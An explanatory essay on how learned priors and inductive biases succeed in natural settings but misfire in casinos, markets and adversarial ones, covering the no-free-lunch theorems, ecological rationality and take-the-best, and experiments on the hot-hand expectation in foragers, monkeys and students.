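# When learned expectations fit natural data but fail in markets, security and other engineered settings

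## Priors, and four kinds of setting in which they can fail

An animal, a person or a computer program that learns from experience must form expectations about cases it has not met. Past cases never settle what those expectations should be, so the learner must also rely on assumptions about what the world is like. In animals and people, some of these assumptions come from evolution and others from a lifetime of experience; in machines, they come from the designers' choices and the training data. They tend to work well in the surroundings that shaped them. Elsewhere, especially in settings that people have built, such as casinos, stock exchanges and computer networks, the same assumptions can produce errors that are regular enough to predict and sometimes to exploit.

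Several fields came to study such errors separately, each with its own terms. Biologists who study animals write of an "evolutionary trap", while researchers who study people write of "mismatch". *Evolution of the polycrisis* suggests that this split may have kept anyone from looking closely at the cues that hold people in such traps. Computer scientists write of distribution shift and adversarial attack. *The roots of rationality*, by Bhui, Dorst and colleagues, calls the research on adaptive behaviour "siloed and fragmented", with debates that recur across disciplines and decades. The common theme they find is that good performance requires a match between the agent and its environment.

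### Terms

A *prior* is what a learner expects before it examines the evidence at hand. A doctor who hears a cough in January and thinks of a cold before tuberculosis is using one. *Inductive bias* is a wider term. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave the usual definition in 1980, quoted by Gordon and desJardins, as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict agreement with the observed cases. "Bias" is a neutral word here. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) points out that among all the generalizations that fit what a learner has seen, at least one gets every later case wrong.

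Nobody writes down a neural network's prior. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) traces it to the network's architecture, the procedure that adjusts the network during training, the scale of its starting values and the rule for when to stop training, none of which comes from the data. These assumptions are just as real as hand-written ones, but they are harder to read and dispute because they are spread across the network's design.

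The *training environment* is the set of conditions that shaped a prior: ancestral surroundings, a person's experience or a training set. *Distribution shift* is a difference in statistics between the training environment and the setting where the learner now operates. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) sorts such shifts into three types. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, as when the doctor starts to see more older patients. In label shift, the frequency of the answers changes, as when an epidemic makes influenza common while its symptoms stay the same. In concept shift, the link between inputs and answers changes, as when a new virus produces the symptoms of a cold. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) instead reserves "concept shift" for the arrival of classes that were absent from training, a definition the new virus also meets.

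*Misgeneralization* occurs when a learner that did well in its training environment makes systematic errors on new cases. The term excludes learners that never did well, which have failed to learn, and scattered mistakes, which are noise.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

A learner cannot do without a prior and let the data decide. David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved this in the 1990s, in results now called the no-free-lunch theorems. In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) explain the idea with an example in which somebody guesses, on each of three mornings, whether that day's bowl of oatmeal will be tasty (T) or not (N), knowing only how the earlier days went. There are eight possible histories, from TTT to NNN. There are 128 possible methods of guessing, since a method must fix a guess for each of seven possible records of the past (including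 the empty one).

One method is to guess T on the first day and then guess that the previous day's outcome will repeat. It makes no mistakes on the history TTT, one on TTN, TNN and NNN, two on TNT, NNT and NTT, and three on NTN. Averaged over the eight histories, it is wrong half the time. Each of the other 127 methods, including guessing T every day, also gets one history entirely right and one entirely wrong, and makes one mistake on three histories and two mistakes on the remaining three.

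*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves this by counting. Suppose that an unknown function gives one of $k$ labels to each of $n$ inputs, and that the learner has seen the labels of $m$ inputs. Then $k^{n-m}$ functions agree with everything it has seen. At any unseen input, exactly $k^{n-m-1}$ of them give each possible label, so every label has the same one-in-$k$ share as before. In the paper's example, the inputs and the labels both run from 0 to 18, and the learner has seen that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would say that 0 goes to 0. But the remainder of $x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$ on division by 19 fits the three observations just as well and sends 0 to 9. Of the $19^{16}$ functions that fit, exactly as many send 0 to 9 as send 0 to 0.

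Past success with other problems does not avoid this difficulty, because a series of learning problems is itself one large learning problem, and the same count applies to it. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model of evolution. Each creature in an infinite population has a fixed function. Every day the creatures receive one number as input, and only those that output the same number survive. After tests on 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors get those three right. But if the first generation was a uniform sample of all functions, the survivors do no better than chance on a new input on the fourth day. Real biology probably never started from a uniform sample, since simple molecular machinery computes simple functions more often than complicated ones, so a bias toward simple functions was present from the beginning.

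Much of the argument over the theorem concerns its uniform average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald discuss an old objection that weighting all histories equally assumes a universe in which learning is impossible, which makes the theorem's conclusion unsurprising. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, replies that the average is a tool for comparing methods and that he does not advocate it as a description of the world (though in 1996, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald note, he did defend it as the average case). For each possible problem, his underlying formula multiplies a term for how the method behaves on it by the probability of meeting it, then sums the products. A method does well to the extent that it suits the problems it is likely to meet. So pointing out that the real world isn't uniform doesn't justify any particular method, since its rivals do better in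 many non-uniform worlds.

They still disagree about who has to justify their position to whom. But Sterkenburg and Grünwald make a weaker claim, which needs no averaging, that every method that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another method does well. This is enough to show that a method's success depends on whether its assumptions match the world.

It doesn't follow that every problem needs its own specially built learner, though people often conclude this. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, observe that almost every dataset in the uniform average is incompressible, meaning that no program much shorter than the data can reproduce it, whereas real datasets compress well. They rearranged tables of figures on advertising clicks and airline delays into images and fed them to networks designed for photographs,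 which learned them anyway. A general preference for simple patterns seems to suit a great many real problems, but it has limits. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, trained over 6,000 small language models, many with one component tuned to a particular kind of text. Tuning helped on all seven datasets, but components tuned to mathematics did worse than the standard ones on ordinary language and code. The fit between simplicity and the world has also been observed but not proved, which is why *Solomonoff induction* (2026) calls the networks' prior "strictly unjustified".

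Goldblum and colleagues also distinguish the failure described by the theorem from one in which a learner masters its problem and then meets shifted or hostile cases. The counting argument doesn't show that a given prior will fail in a casino or against a hacker, which would take evidence from those settings.

### Predicting that the last outcome repeats

The repeat rule from the oatmeal example, "predict that the last outcome repeats", lets us measure how well an expectation matches a setting. In a long sequence with two possible outcomes, such as heads and tails or food and no food, the *alternation probability* is the chance that the next outcome differs from the last. The rule is right whenever the outcome does not change, so its accuracy is 1 minus the alternation probability. A sequence is *clumpy* if outcomes repeat more often than they would by chance, which here means an alternation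 probability below 0.5.

| Source of the outcomes | Alternation probability | Predict a repeat | Predict a switch | Guess by coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumpy world | 0.3 | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Fair coin | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Alternating world | 0.7 | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| Opponent who knows the guesser's rule | the opponent's choice | 0% | 0% | 50% |

The coin-flipping guesser gets 50% everywhere because a fair coin matches any outcome half the time, however that outcome came about. Against an opponent, this holds only if the opponent must choose before seeing the coin. The 50% is an expected score. Over 100 guesses the standard deviation is 5, so a score of 43 or 56 is unremarkable. In exchange for this protection, the guesser gives up 20 percentage points in the clumpy world.

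The repeat rule scores below chance both in an alternating world and against an opponent who knows the rule, but the remedies differ. In the alternating world, a guesser who notices the problem can reverse the rule and score 70% from then on. Noticing it requires usable feedback, and Bhui and colleagues cite a distinction between "kind" environments, where feedback is prompt and complete, and "wicked" ones, where it is late, partial or absent. Against the opponent, reversing the rule works only until the opponent finds out.

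### Settings outside the training environment

A setting is *random by design* when its makers have removed every pattern. On a roulette wheel with a single zero, red has 18 chances in 37 whether the last five spins were red or black. A prior belief in streaks does harm by giving people a reason to bet, or to bet more. It does not make their predictions less accurate, since no other rule would do better.

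Other settings are *engineered without regard to the learner*. People built them for their own purposes, and they happen to contain something that triggers an old response. The biologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz described the classic case in 1983. *This beetle's misplaced affection has deadly consequences* (Van Den Berg, 2021) recounts that they were studying insects near Dongara in Western Australia when they found a male jewel beetle trying to mate with a discarded stubbie, a squat beer bottle. They found more males on other bottles, then laid four stubbies on open ground where passing beetles could see them. KUNC's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013) quotes their finding that within 30 minutes two of the bottles had attracted beetles. Six males mounted the bottles in all, and none left until the researchers removed it. One male stayed on while ants bit his genitals, according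 to WGBH's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013). The bottles had long been dry and the males did not gather at the opening, so beer was not the lure.

Gwynne and Rentz attributed the behaviour to the shining glass's resemblance to the colour and markings of a large female's wing cases. *How urbanization affects sexual communication* treats this explanation as speculative and harm to the population as possible but unmeasured. The sample was also small, at six beetles on four bottles. Still, the behaviour closely fits the definition of misgeneralization. Before such bottles existed, a male would have found females by approaching anything with that colour and sheen, and the brewer was not trying to attract beetles.

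*A potential evolutionary trap for the extended phenotype of a nematomorph parasite* describes a parasitic worm that gets its host, a mantis, to enter water by making horizontally polarized light attractive to it. Asphalt reflects light with much the same polarization as permanent water, and in a field experiment infected mantises walked on asphalt roads more often than on cement ones. But treating similar things alike can also help animals. *Comparative cognition for conservationists* notes that it lets prey flee an unfamiliar predator because the predator resembles a familiar one.

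In a *competitive* setting, other people act on the same pattern until it vanishes or reverses. Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, imagines 100 people who decide each week, without consulting one another, whether to go to a bar that is pleasant only if fewer than 60 come. They might forecast the same attendance as last week. If everybody uses this rule and 35 people came last week, everybody expects 35 and all 100 go. The next week everybody expects 100 and nobody goes. The bar then alternates between full and empty, so a sensible-sounding rule is wrong every week, although nobody is trying to defeat it. In Arthur's simulations, each person held several forecasting rules and acted on whichever had been most accurate. Cycles disappeared quickly once some of the rules could detect them, and average attendance settled at 60.

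An *adversarial* setting contains an opponent who chooses cases to make the learner fail. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues point out that essentially all data-mining methods assume that the data miner's activities don't affect the process that produces the data. Spammers, fraudsters and network intruders break that assumption by changing what they send until the classifier lets it through, so its performance can fall rapidly after deployment. Deciding by coin flip is little help to the defender, since a spam filter that did so would throw away half of the honest mail.

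Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, limit the field to attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning systems. They exclude flaws that cause failures without an attacker, such as inaccuracy, so a beer bottle that fools beetles would not count as an attack. The distinction matters to anyone who measures error rates. Brewers would not redesign the bottle if beetles learned to ignore it, but a spammer whose messages stop getting through has every reason to write new ones.

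## Why a biased rule can predict better than an unbiased one

Psychologists have built a theory of rationality on the idea that a learning method succeeds only where its assumptions suit the world. The theory goes back to Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, who doubted that people could list every possible outcome, rank them all and give each a probability, as economic models assumed. In the 1950s he proposed that people settle for an option that is good enough. Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues (2022), in *Studies in Ecological Rationality*, trace the theory to his further suggestion in 1956 that an organism's surroundings often have properties that let it choose by simpler means.

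*Ecological rationality* is the view that a rule of thumb is rational to the degree that it fits the structure of the environment where people use it. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his group developed it from the 1990s onward. In *Environments That Make Us Smart*, Todd and Gigerenzer describe the mind as an "adaptive toolbox" of simple rules and try to explain how each rule exploits patterns of information in its environment. Their main rivals were Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who from the 1970s compared people's judgements with logic and probability theory and treated the departures as biases.

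Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) argue in *Homo Heuristicus* that a rule that ignores some of the information can predict more accurately than one that uses it all, even if gathering and processing information took no effort. This is a stronger claim than the usual defence of rules of thumb, which is that they save effort but lose some accuracy.

### Bias, variance and noise

Their argument rests on a standard result in statistics. Suppose that a forager samples $n$ bushes in a thicket and then predicts how many berries the next bush holds. Write $\mu$ for the thicket's true average, $y$ for the number on the next bush and $\hat{y}$ for the prediction. The prediction depends on which bushes the forager happened to sample, so write $m$ for its average over all the samples that the forager might have drawn. The error then splits into three parts:

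$$y - \hat{y} = (\mu - m) + (m - \hat{y}) + (y - \mu)$$

Square both sides and average over many samples and many next bushes. The cross terms average to zero, provided that the next bush is independent of the sampled ones, which leaves

$$\text{expected squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}.$$

*Bias* is the gap between the truth and the average prediction. *Variance* is how much the prediction changes from one sample to another. *Noise* is the random variation in the bushes themselves, which no forager can remove.

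Suppose the thicket averages 12 berries a bush with a standard deviation of 6, so the noise is 36. One forager predicts the average of the $n$ sampled bushes, which has no bias and a variance of $36/n$. Another always predicts 10, the usual figure in other thickets, regardless of the sample, which gives a squared bias of 4 and no variance. A third predicts the midpoint of those two predictions, which has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of $9/n$. The table shows the sum of squared bias, variance and noise for each forager.

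| Bushes sampled | Sample average | Always 10 | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 + 9 + 36 = 45 | 4 + 0 + 36 = 40 | 1 + 2.25 + 36 = 39.25 |
| 9 | 0 + 4 + 36 = 40 | 4 + 0 + 36 = 40 | 1 + 1 + 36 = 38 |
| 36 | 0 + 1 + 36 = 37 | 4 + 0 + 36 = 40 | 1 + 0.25 + 36 = 37.25 |

With four bushes, the only unbiased forager does worst. The forager who always says 10 is wrong about this thicket, but not by much, and four bushes are too few to improve on that guess. By 36 bushes, the order has reversed. The midpoint, which works like a prior partly updated on evidence, does well throughout.

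Gigerenzer and Brighton show the same effect with curves. They invented a place whose temperature over the year follows a cubic curve, took 30 noisy readings and fitted polynomials of different degrees. A polynomial of degree 10 can reproduce a cubic but a quadratic cannot, so the quadratic is biased. But the quadratic predicted new readings better, because the degree-10 polynomial also fitted the noise.

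*Statistical foundations of ecological rationality* (Brighton, 2020) compares two ways to guess the home address of a burglar who committed 15 burglaries in Baltimore County, Maryland, while living at one address. One is to take the average position of the crimes. The other is to assume that burglars strike less often farther from home, and to search the map for the likeliest address. Given all 15 sites, the search was almost exactly right and the average position was about 1.5 kilometres out. Brighton then repeatedly drew smaller samples from the 15. With fewer than nine crimes, the average position came closer, because the likeliest address varied widely from sample to sample. The crossover at nine has no wider significance, because this is one burglar and every sample came from the same 15 sites, so the variance had to vanish as the samples approached 15.

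### Take-the-best

The rule that Gigerenzer's group has tested most is called *take-the-best*. It applies when somebody has to say which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two German cities has more people, and knows some yes-or-no facts, or cues, about them. Is the city a state capital? Does it have a football team in the top division? Each cue has a *validity*, the share of correct answers among the pairs in which the cue separates the two cities:

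$$v = \frac{\text{correct inferences from the cue}}{\text{all inferences the cue allows}}$$

The person checks the cues in order of validity, stops at the first one that separates the cities and chooses the city it favours. Suppose being a capital is the best cue and having a football team is the next best. If neither city is a capital and only the first has a team, the person chooses the first city, no matter how many of the remaining cues favour the second.

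Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1999) compared take-the-best with two other methods on 20 data sets from psychology, biology, sociology and economics, half of them from a textbook on regression. Multiple regression gives every cue the weight that best fits the known cases, while tallying counts the favourable cues without weighting them. One task was to judge which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. Each method was fitted to one half of the data and tested on the other. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that regression excelled at fitting the first half but was the least accurate at predicting the second. Take-the-best predicted most accurately on average and used only 2.4 cues per decision, against 7.7 for each of the others. Experienced decision theorists who were asked to guess the result had consistently predicted that take-the-best would score 5 to 10 percentage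 points below regression.

Chater, Oaksford and colleagues (2003) tested take-the-best against stronger competitors on the city problem: a neural network, two methods that compare a new case with stored ones, and a program that grows decision trees. Take-the-best matched or beat them when the methods trained on up to 40% of the cities, and fell behind when they trained on more. But the test included the training cities, which favours methods that memorize. When Brighton repeated the test on unseen cities only, take-the-best led at every sample size. He found the same pattern in most of 20 data sets.

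Brighton's work also points to the cause. He changed one step of take-the-best so that it ranked each cue by how well it did on the pairs that earlier cues had left undecided. This accounts for overlap between cues but needs many more estimates from the same few cases, and accuracy fell to the level of the competitors. The cues in the city problem do overlap, with correlations between −0.25 and 0.54, and the original take-the-best ignores that overlap. An assumption that is false in a setting can evidently still improve predictions there if it adds less error than it prevents.

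Wübben and Wangenheim (2008) compared how well a statistical model and a managers' rule predicted which customers would buy again. The rule assumes that anyone who has bought nothing for a set period, such as nine months, will not buy again. Both used 40 weeks of records to predict the next 40. According to Brighton, the rule was right for 83% of clothing customers and the model for 75%. For airline customers the figures were 77% and 74%, and for music customers both were right 77% of the time. Haldane and Madouros (2012) studied 8,500 American banks, of which 442 had gone into receivership. When they estimated their models from small samples, a single measure of liquidity predicted failure better than the full set of five standard indicators.

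The claim is more modest for newer learning methods. In *The rationality wars*, Gigerenzer (2024) writes that his group found data sets on which simple rules matched or outperformed random forests and support vector machines, two common machine-learning methods. This does not show how common such data sets are. An advantage that comes from low variance should also shrink as data accumulate.

### Where take-the-best should do well

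Take-the-best suits environments in which the importance of the cues falls off steeply. If four cues deserve weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, the last three add up to only 7, so a weighted sum always gives the same answer as take-the-best. Katsikopoulos and Martignon (2006) proved a related result for cues that are independent of one another given the right answer. Take-the-best is then optimal if the odds for each cue, $v/(1-v)$ for a cue of validity $v$, exceed the product of the odds for all the later ones. Validities of 0.95, 0.8 and 0.7 give odds of 19, 4 and about 2.3, which meet this condition because 19 is more than 4 × 2.3 and 4 is more than 2.3. Take-the-best also tends to do well when the cues largely repeat one another, because stopping early then loses little information.

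These proofs concern how well the rule fits known cases. Gigerenzer and Brighton built an artificial environment with steeply falling weights, where take-the-best has no bias, and it still predicted worse than a variant that allows for overlap between cues. In a second artificial environment, where every cue was as closely related to the answer as it could be, take-the-best predicted better than the variant. Variance accounted for almost all of the difference in both environments. Gigerenzer later wrote that no linear model can predict better than take-the-best if the weights fall exponentially. The proof supports this when the right order of the cues is already known, but not when it has to be estimated from a few cases.

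### Credit for the reasoner or for the environment

One can accept all of this and still question, on philosophical grounds, what it has to do with human rationality. Boudry, Vlerick and McKay (2014), in *Can evolution get us off the hook?*, agree that many laboratory puzzles were unfairly artificial. They object to the further step from "this habit served our ancestors well" to "people who follow it are rational", which they call a "locus shift". Coughing and fever err on the side of caution because a needless cough does less harm than an unchecked infection, yet nobody calls a coughing patient rational, since natural selection produced the design and the patient deserves no credit for it. By the same reasoning, a person whose inherited habit misfires in a modern setting has still made a mistake. Defenders of ecological rationality answer that one shouldn't be surprised when a screwdriver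 used as a crowbar breaks, but a person, unlike a screwdriver, can look ahead.

Boudry and colleagues add that the same behaviour can have different causes. Suppose two people jump when leaves rustle. One believes a predator is there, while the other thinks it unlikely but jumps because a needless jump does almost no harm. They consider the second person's response fully rational, like fastening a seat belt without expecting a crash. The difference matters when the setting changes. If both people learn that the wood has no predators, the second has no more reason to jump, but the first may go on believing in one.

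The contests measure accuracy and don't assign credit, so the objection doesn't affect their results, but it does limit what anyone can infer from them about people. Gigerenzer's partial reply is that his theory also covers rules that people adopt on purpose, as in medical diagnosis and management. A manager who settled on a nine-month rule after watching customers for years has done some reasoning, which may not be true of a gambler who inherited an expectation of streaks.

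### Choosing the right rule

Some evidence suggests that people choose rules to suit the question. Under one of the simplest rules, a person who has heard of only one of two cities assumes that it is the larger. This works well for Swiss cities, with a validity of 0.86. But recognition is almost useless (0.51) for judging which city is farther from Interlaken, in the centre of the country. Pohl (2006), whom Gigerenzer and Brighton cite, reported that 89% of people relied on recognition for population but only 54% for distance.

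Gigerenzer and Brighton name two influences, besides the structure of the task, on how people learn which rule to use. Memory limits the choice to rules whose cues people can recall, and feedback strengthens rules that have worked. An experiment by Leuker, Pachur and colleagues (2018) suggests that people can learn the structure of an environment even without feedback. Participants put prices on gambles. One group saw gambles in which large prizes were unlikely, as they usually are in life. For a second group large prizes were likely, and for a third the size of a prize was unrelated to its chance. Nobody told them to look for a pattern. Later they chose between a sure sum and a larger prize with an unstated chance. Hertwig and colleagues report that when the uncertain prize was high, people who had seen likely large prizes took the gamble about three times in five, while those who had seen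 unlikely ones took it about once in five.

Learning one pattern in a laboratory is much easier than assembling a whole toolbox. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2019), in *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*, modelled a toolbox as a set of short decision trees plus another tree that selects among them. They proved that any process guaranteed to find even a minimally adequate toolbox for a given environment would need astronomical amounts of computation. This holds whether the process is natural selection, learning or a mixture, and whether or not the toolbox evolves along with the environment. The proof doesn't rule out finding an adequate toolbox by luck or in easy cases. They call the adaptive toolbox theory "crucially incomplete" rather than false, and note that Bayesian theories of the mind face a similar difficulty.

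A deeper problem, according to the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, is that anyone using a rule that suits one environment needs a way to tell which environment they are in, especially if environments change. The no-free-lunch theorems rule out a complete list of the form "in environment 1, use method 1; in environment 2, use method 2". Schurz (2014) points out in *Cognitive success* that following such a list would be the best policy everywhere, which would bring back the universal standard of rationality that the theory set out to replace. Without the list, the theory still needs rules for choosing among local rules, and these have to be fairly general but cannot be fully general.

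Schurz criticizes the existing rules for choosing a prediction method. Todd and Gigerenzer advise people to rely on recognition when its validity exceeds 0.5, but people usually learn the validity only afterwards, and anyone with a better method should use that instead. Todd and Gigerenzer also recommend take-the-best where the cues are redundant, but Schurz and his colleague Thorn constructed environments with redundant cues where weighting does better, and others without redundancy where take-the-best does better. Schurz's own solution, meta-induction, weights the available methods by their past success.

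### Whether a rational rule must be the best one

Critics such as Chater and Oaksford argue that ecological rationality needs a further explanation of why a simple rule works when it does. They think the explanation must be that the rule approximates the best possible inference from the true probabilities.

Brighton replies that in many important problems nobody knows the true probabilities, and there may be none to know. The reasons banks fail, for example, change with each new regulation. An analyst can always write down a probability model and derive the optimal decision from it, but a decision that is optimal in the model may do badly in the world. Brighton borrows Leo Breiman's distinction between statisticians who model how nature produces the data and those who treat that process as a black box and ask only which method predicts best. Ecological rationality belongs with the second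 approach. By its standard, one rule is more rational than another for a given task if it predicts better there, even if nobody knows what the best possible rule would be. In Brighton's view, a rule can also succeed when its hidden assumptions are false and, like take-the-best, may succeed partly because they are false in a way that reduces variance.

This seems a good answer to Chater and Oaksford, though it has a limitation that Brighton partly acknowledges. Measuring bias requires knowing the truth, so the decomposition can fully explain a result only in artificial examples or in cases where the answer has come to light, like the burglar's address. The reply also leaves much of Schurz's dilemma unresolved, because comparing past predictions shows only which rule was better in the past. Someone choosing today must still judge whether today is similar.

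### When the setting changes

Gigerenzer and Brighton think that simple rules also have an advantage when conditions change. They imagine three designs for a mind and recommend one with several biased tools for a world where "the future may change in unforeseen ways". The idea is plausible, since a rule with little fitted to old data has little that can go out of date. But in most of their contests the training and test cases come from the same data set, so nothing has changed between the two. The customer study comes closer to testing the idea, because it predicted later weeks from earlier ones.

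The formula gives more mixed results if the forager moves to a thicket that averages 20 berries a bush. Always predicting 10 now has an expected squared error of 136. Predicting the average of four bushes from the new thicket still has an error of 45. But if the four bushes came from the old thicket, the error is 109, which is nearly as bad as always predicting 10. Low variance protects against an unlucky sample but doesn't correct for sampling the wrong thicket.

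How well take-the-best works after a shift depends largely on the kind of shift. If the mix of cities changes but capitals still tend to be larger, the rule still works. If a concept shift reverses the link between cue and answer, the rule is wrong on most of the pairs that its top cue separates, because it ignores the other cues for those pairs. Hertwig and colleagues accept that a mind tuned to one structure may make the wrong bet. They want theories of how environments get their structure, so that researchers can predict when that structure will break down. On their account, large prizes are unlikely because people compete for them, so this pattern should be missing from a newly formed market, or wherever a resource is too plentiful to compete for.

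The defence does not cover casinos. Gigerenzer distinguishes risk, where the outcomes and their probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where nobody can list everything that might happen. He treats lotteries and roulette as risk, to which ordinary probability theory applies.

### Opponents who exploit a rule

The researchers who developed this theory have written much less about opponents. Brighton mentions only a hypothetical adversary, who adds random error to a forecaster's predictions and so contributes to the noise term. A real adversary would not choose errors at random. Take-the-best looks especially exposed, because anyone who can fake its top cue can determine the decision without touching the others. Gigerenzer and Brighton remark in passing that unpredictability can be rational in competitive games.

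The philosopher Kim Sterelny argued in 2003 that simple rules do well mainly where nothing responds to them, and would fail in a social world full of rivals: "Catching a ball is one problem; catching a liar is another." Spiliopoulos and Hertwig (2020) tested this with a computer tournament, which Hertwig and colleagues describe. Ten strategies competed in randomly generated games, each played once by two players who chose at the same time. The 969 environments differed in the number of actions (2 to 20), the share of payoffs hidden from the players (0 to 80%) and whether the players' interests agreed, conflicted or were unrelated.

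A simple rule called Level-1 did very well. It averages the player's own payoff for each action over everything the opponent might do and picks the action with the highest average, ignoring the opponent's payoffs. The standard solution in game theory is the Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Level-1 beat it on all three measures of success, including one that paired each strategy with the opponent that hurt it most. The equilibrium is the best reply only to an opponent who also plays it, and its performance fell more when payoffs were missing.

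The tournament is good evidence that simple rules don't always fail among rivals, but its rivals were mild. One of the ten strategies, Level-2, plays the best reply to Level-1, but it does so to raise its own payoff, not to lower the other player's. Even in the most competitive games, the two players' payoffs had a correlation of only −0.5, compared with −1 in a pure contest. Each game was played once, so nobody could study an opponent's habits, and a computer drew the games at random, so nobody could choose a game that Level-1 would play badly. In penny matching, where one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ, both of a player's actions have an average payoff of zero, so Level-1 provides no basis for choosing between them.

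## Expecting streaks: foragers, children and gamblers

A forager who finds berries on one bush usually does well to try the bush beside it. In 2009 the psychologist Andreas Wilke and the anthropologist Clark Barrett proposed that natural selection led people to expect such clumps, and that people carry this expectation over to coins, roulette wheels and other sources whose outcomes are independent. Psychologists call the expectation *positive recency* or belief in a *hot hand*, the latter after basketball players who seem to keep scoring once they have scored a few times. On this hypothesis, foraging was the training environment for an expectation that misgeneralizes in settings such as casinos.

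The biological premise is that plants and animals seldom spread out at random, because individuals affect one another. Some keep apart and end up evenly spaced, but more gather to mate, raise young, feed or share a good habitat. Wilke and others tested this premise in 2018 by mapping 15 resources, including geese, cows, wild forest, water, occupied parking spaces and taken seats in a café. They used a method from ecology that divides a scene into zones and classes a resource as clumped if the zones containing it border one another more often than they would by chance. According to *Hot hand thinking in children* (Wilke, DeLaBruere and colleagues, 2025), natural resources and many human-made ones were clumped, random arrangements were much less common, and evenly spaced ones were very rare.

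The maps support the premise, although they show present-day scenes that the researchers chose. They also leave out depletion: picking a bush clean makes another find there less likely. A bigger problem for the evolutionary claim is that café seats and parking spaces are clumped too, so a modern child could learn to expect clumps from daily life without inheriting the expectation.

### Fruit trees and coin tosses

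Wilke and Barrett tested 32 students in Los Angeles and 32 Shuar, who hunt and grow crops in the Ecuadorian Amazon, with a computer game. The players searched a series of places and predicted each time whether the next one would hold what they were looking for, such as fruit, a bird's nest or a parking space. They also predicted coin tosses. Every sequence was random. Scheibehenne, Wilke and Todd recount in *Expectations of clumpy resources influence predictions of sequential events* (2011) that the Shuar expected streaks in everything, and the students as a group expected them in everything except coin tosses. The effect was strongest for natural resources. According to Science News' *In the Zone*, about half of the students and nearly all of the Shuar usually predicted that the last toss would repeat.

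Wilke concludes that expecting streaks is an evolved default, which people have to unlearn where outcomes are truly random. The students had presumably had more practice with coins. But both groups grew up around things that come in clumps, the Shuar around plants and animals and the students around shops and parking spaces. Their agreement therefore doesn't show whether people inherit the expectation or learn it.

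Thomas Gilovich, a psychologist who helped start the research on hot hands, offers an explanation that does not depend on a history of foraging. He told Science News that players may see a few clusters in a short random sample and assume that the longer sequence will look the same. This does not by itself explain why people expect streaks more readily than alternation, since a short random sample can by chance contain more of either than the longer sequence does.

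Studies of other species might show how old the expectation is. In *Hot-hand bias in rhesus monkeys*, Blanchard, Wilke and Hayden (2014) had three monkeys play a gambling game in which they chose left or right and received a reward if they chose correctly (University of Rochester). The monkeys did better when rewards were clumped than when they alternated. When the correct side was random, they still chose as if they expected a streak. They kept this up for weeks, over an average of 1,244 trials in each condition (NDTV).

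The university says the monkeys favoured one side on random trials, but that could also be a simple preference for left or right. The difference between their scores with clumped and alternating rewards is better evidence that they expected streaks, although there were only three monkeys. A monkey that always chose left would score the same in both cases, provided that the two sides were rewarded equally often.

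Rats behave somewhat similarly. *Lateral orbitofrontal cortex promotes trial-by-trial learning of risky, but not spatial, biases* reports that rats were more likely to gamble after a gamble that won, although the trials were independent. After a loss, their willingness to gamble did not change. Animals tend to repeat whatever has just earned a reward, and Scheibehenne and colleagues acknowledge that this general habit could also account for much of what people do. The habit could itself have evolved because conditions tend to persist, but then the prior would concern persistence of every kind, and the clumping of food would be only one example.

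### A choice between two slot machines

Since no guessing rule beats another on a random sequence, Scheibehenne and colleagues designed an experiment in which a wrong expectation would lower a student's chance of winning money. They showed 238 students at Indiana University two simulated slot machines, each of which produced one of two symbols. One machine was random, and the other followed a streaky pattern for some students and an alternating pattern for others. On each round, a student picked a machine and predicted its next symbol. The two students with the most correct predictions would each win $50.

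The experimenters helped the students by explaining that one machine had a flawed random generator, what the two kinds of flaw were and how a player could exploit them. They also kept the last 21 symbols from each machine on the screen. After 21 practice rounds on each machine, the students could choose freely for 208 rounds.

Among the patterned machines, the streaky ones had alternation probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4, and the alternating ones had 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8. The two sets are equally far from 0.5, so they were equally profitable for anyone who found the right rule. On a machine with an alternation probability of 0.7, someone who always predicted a switch would be right in about 146 of 208 rounds on average, compared with 104 on the random machine.

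Students chose the patterned machine 70.1% of the time when it was streaky but only 47.3% of the time when it alternated. When the alternation was mild or moderate (0.6 or 0.7), they preferred the random machine on average and so passed up winnings. Most choices went to the alternating machine only at 0.8. Accuracy was 59.2% on streaky machines, 52.9% on alternating ones and 49.8% on random ones.

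The students also tended to predict that the last outcome would repeat. The researchers counted how often a student stayed with a symbol after a correct prediction and switched after a wrong one, which with two symbols is the same as predicting a repeat. On the random machine, 60.8% of guesses fitted this rule. On alternating machines, where predicting a change works better, students did so only 48.5% of the time, and only 38.9% of the time when the alternation was mild.

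Feedback did not reliably correct the error. Students with a strongly alternating machine chose it more often over the rounds, but those with a mildly or moderately alternating one chose it less often. This resembles the "wicked" environments described earlier, even though the feedback here was immediate and complete. When the alternation is mild, people who guess repeats are still right often, which may be enough to keep them using the rule.

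This is the best evidence that people favour streaks over equally strong patterns of the opposite kind. It also answers part of Gilovich's objection, because misreading short samples would not obviously produce such an asymmetry. But it does not show where the asymmetry comes from, because the students were about 20 years old on average and had had ample time to learn it.

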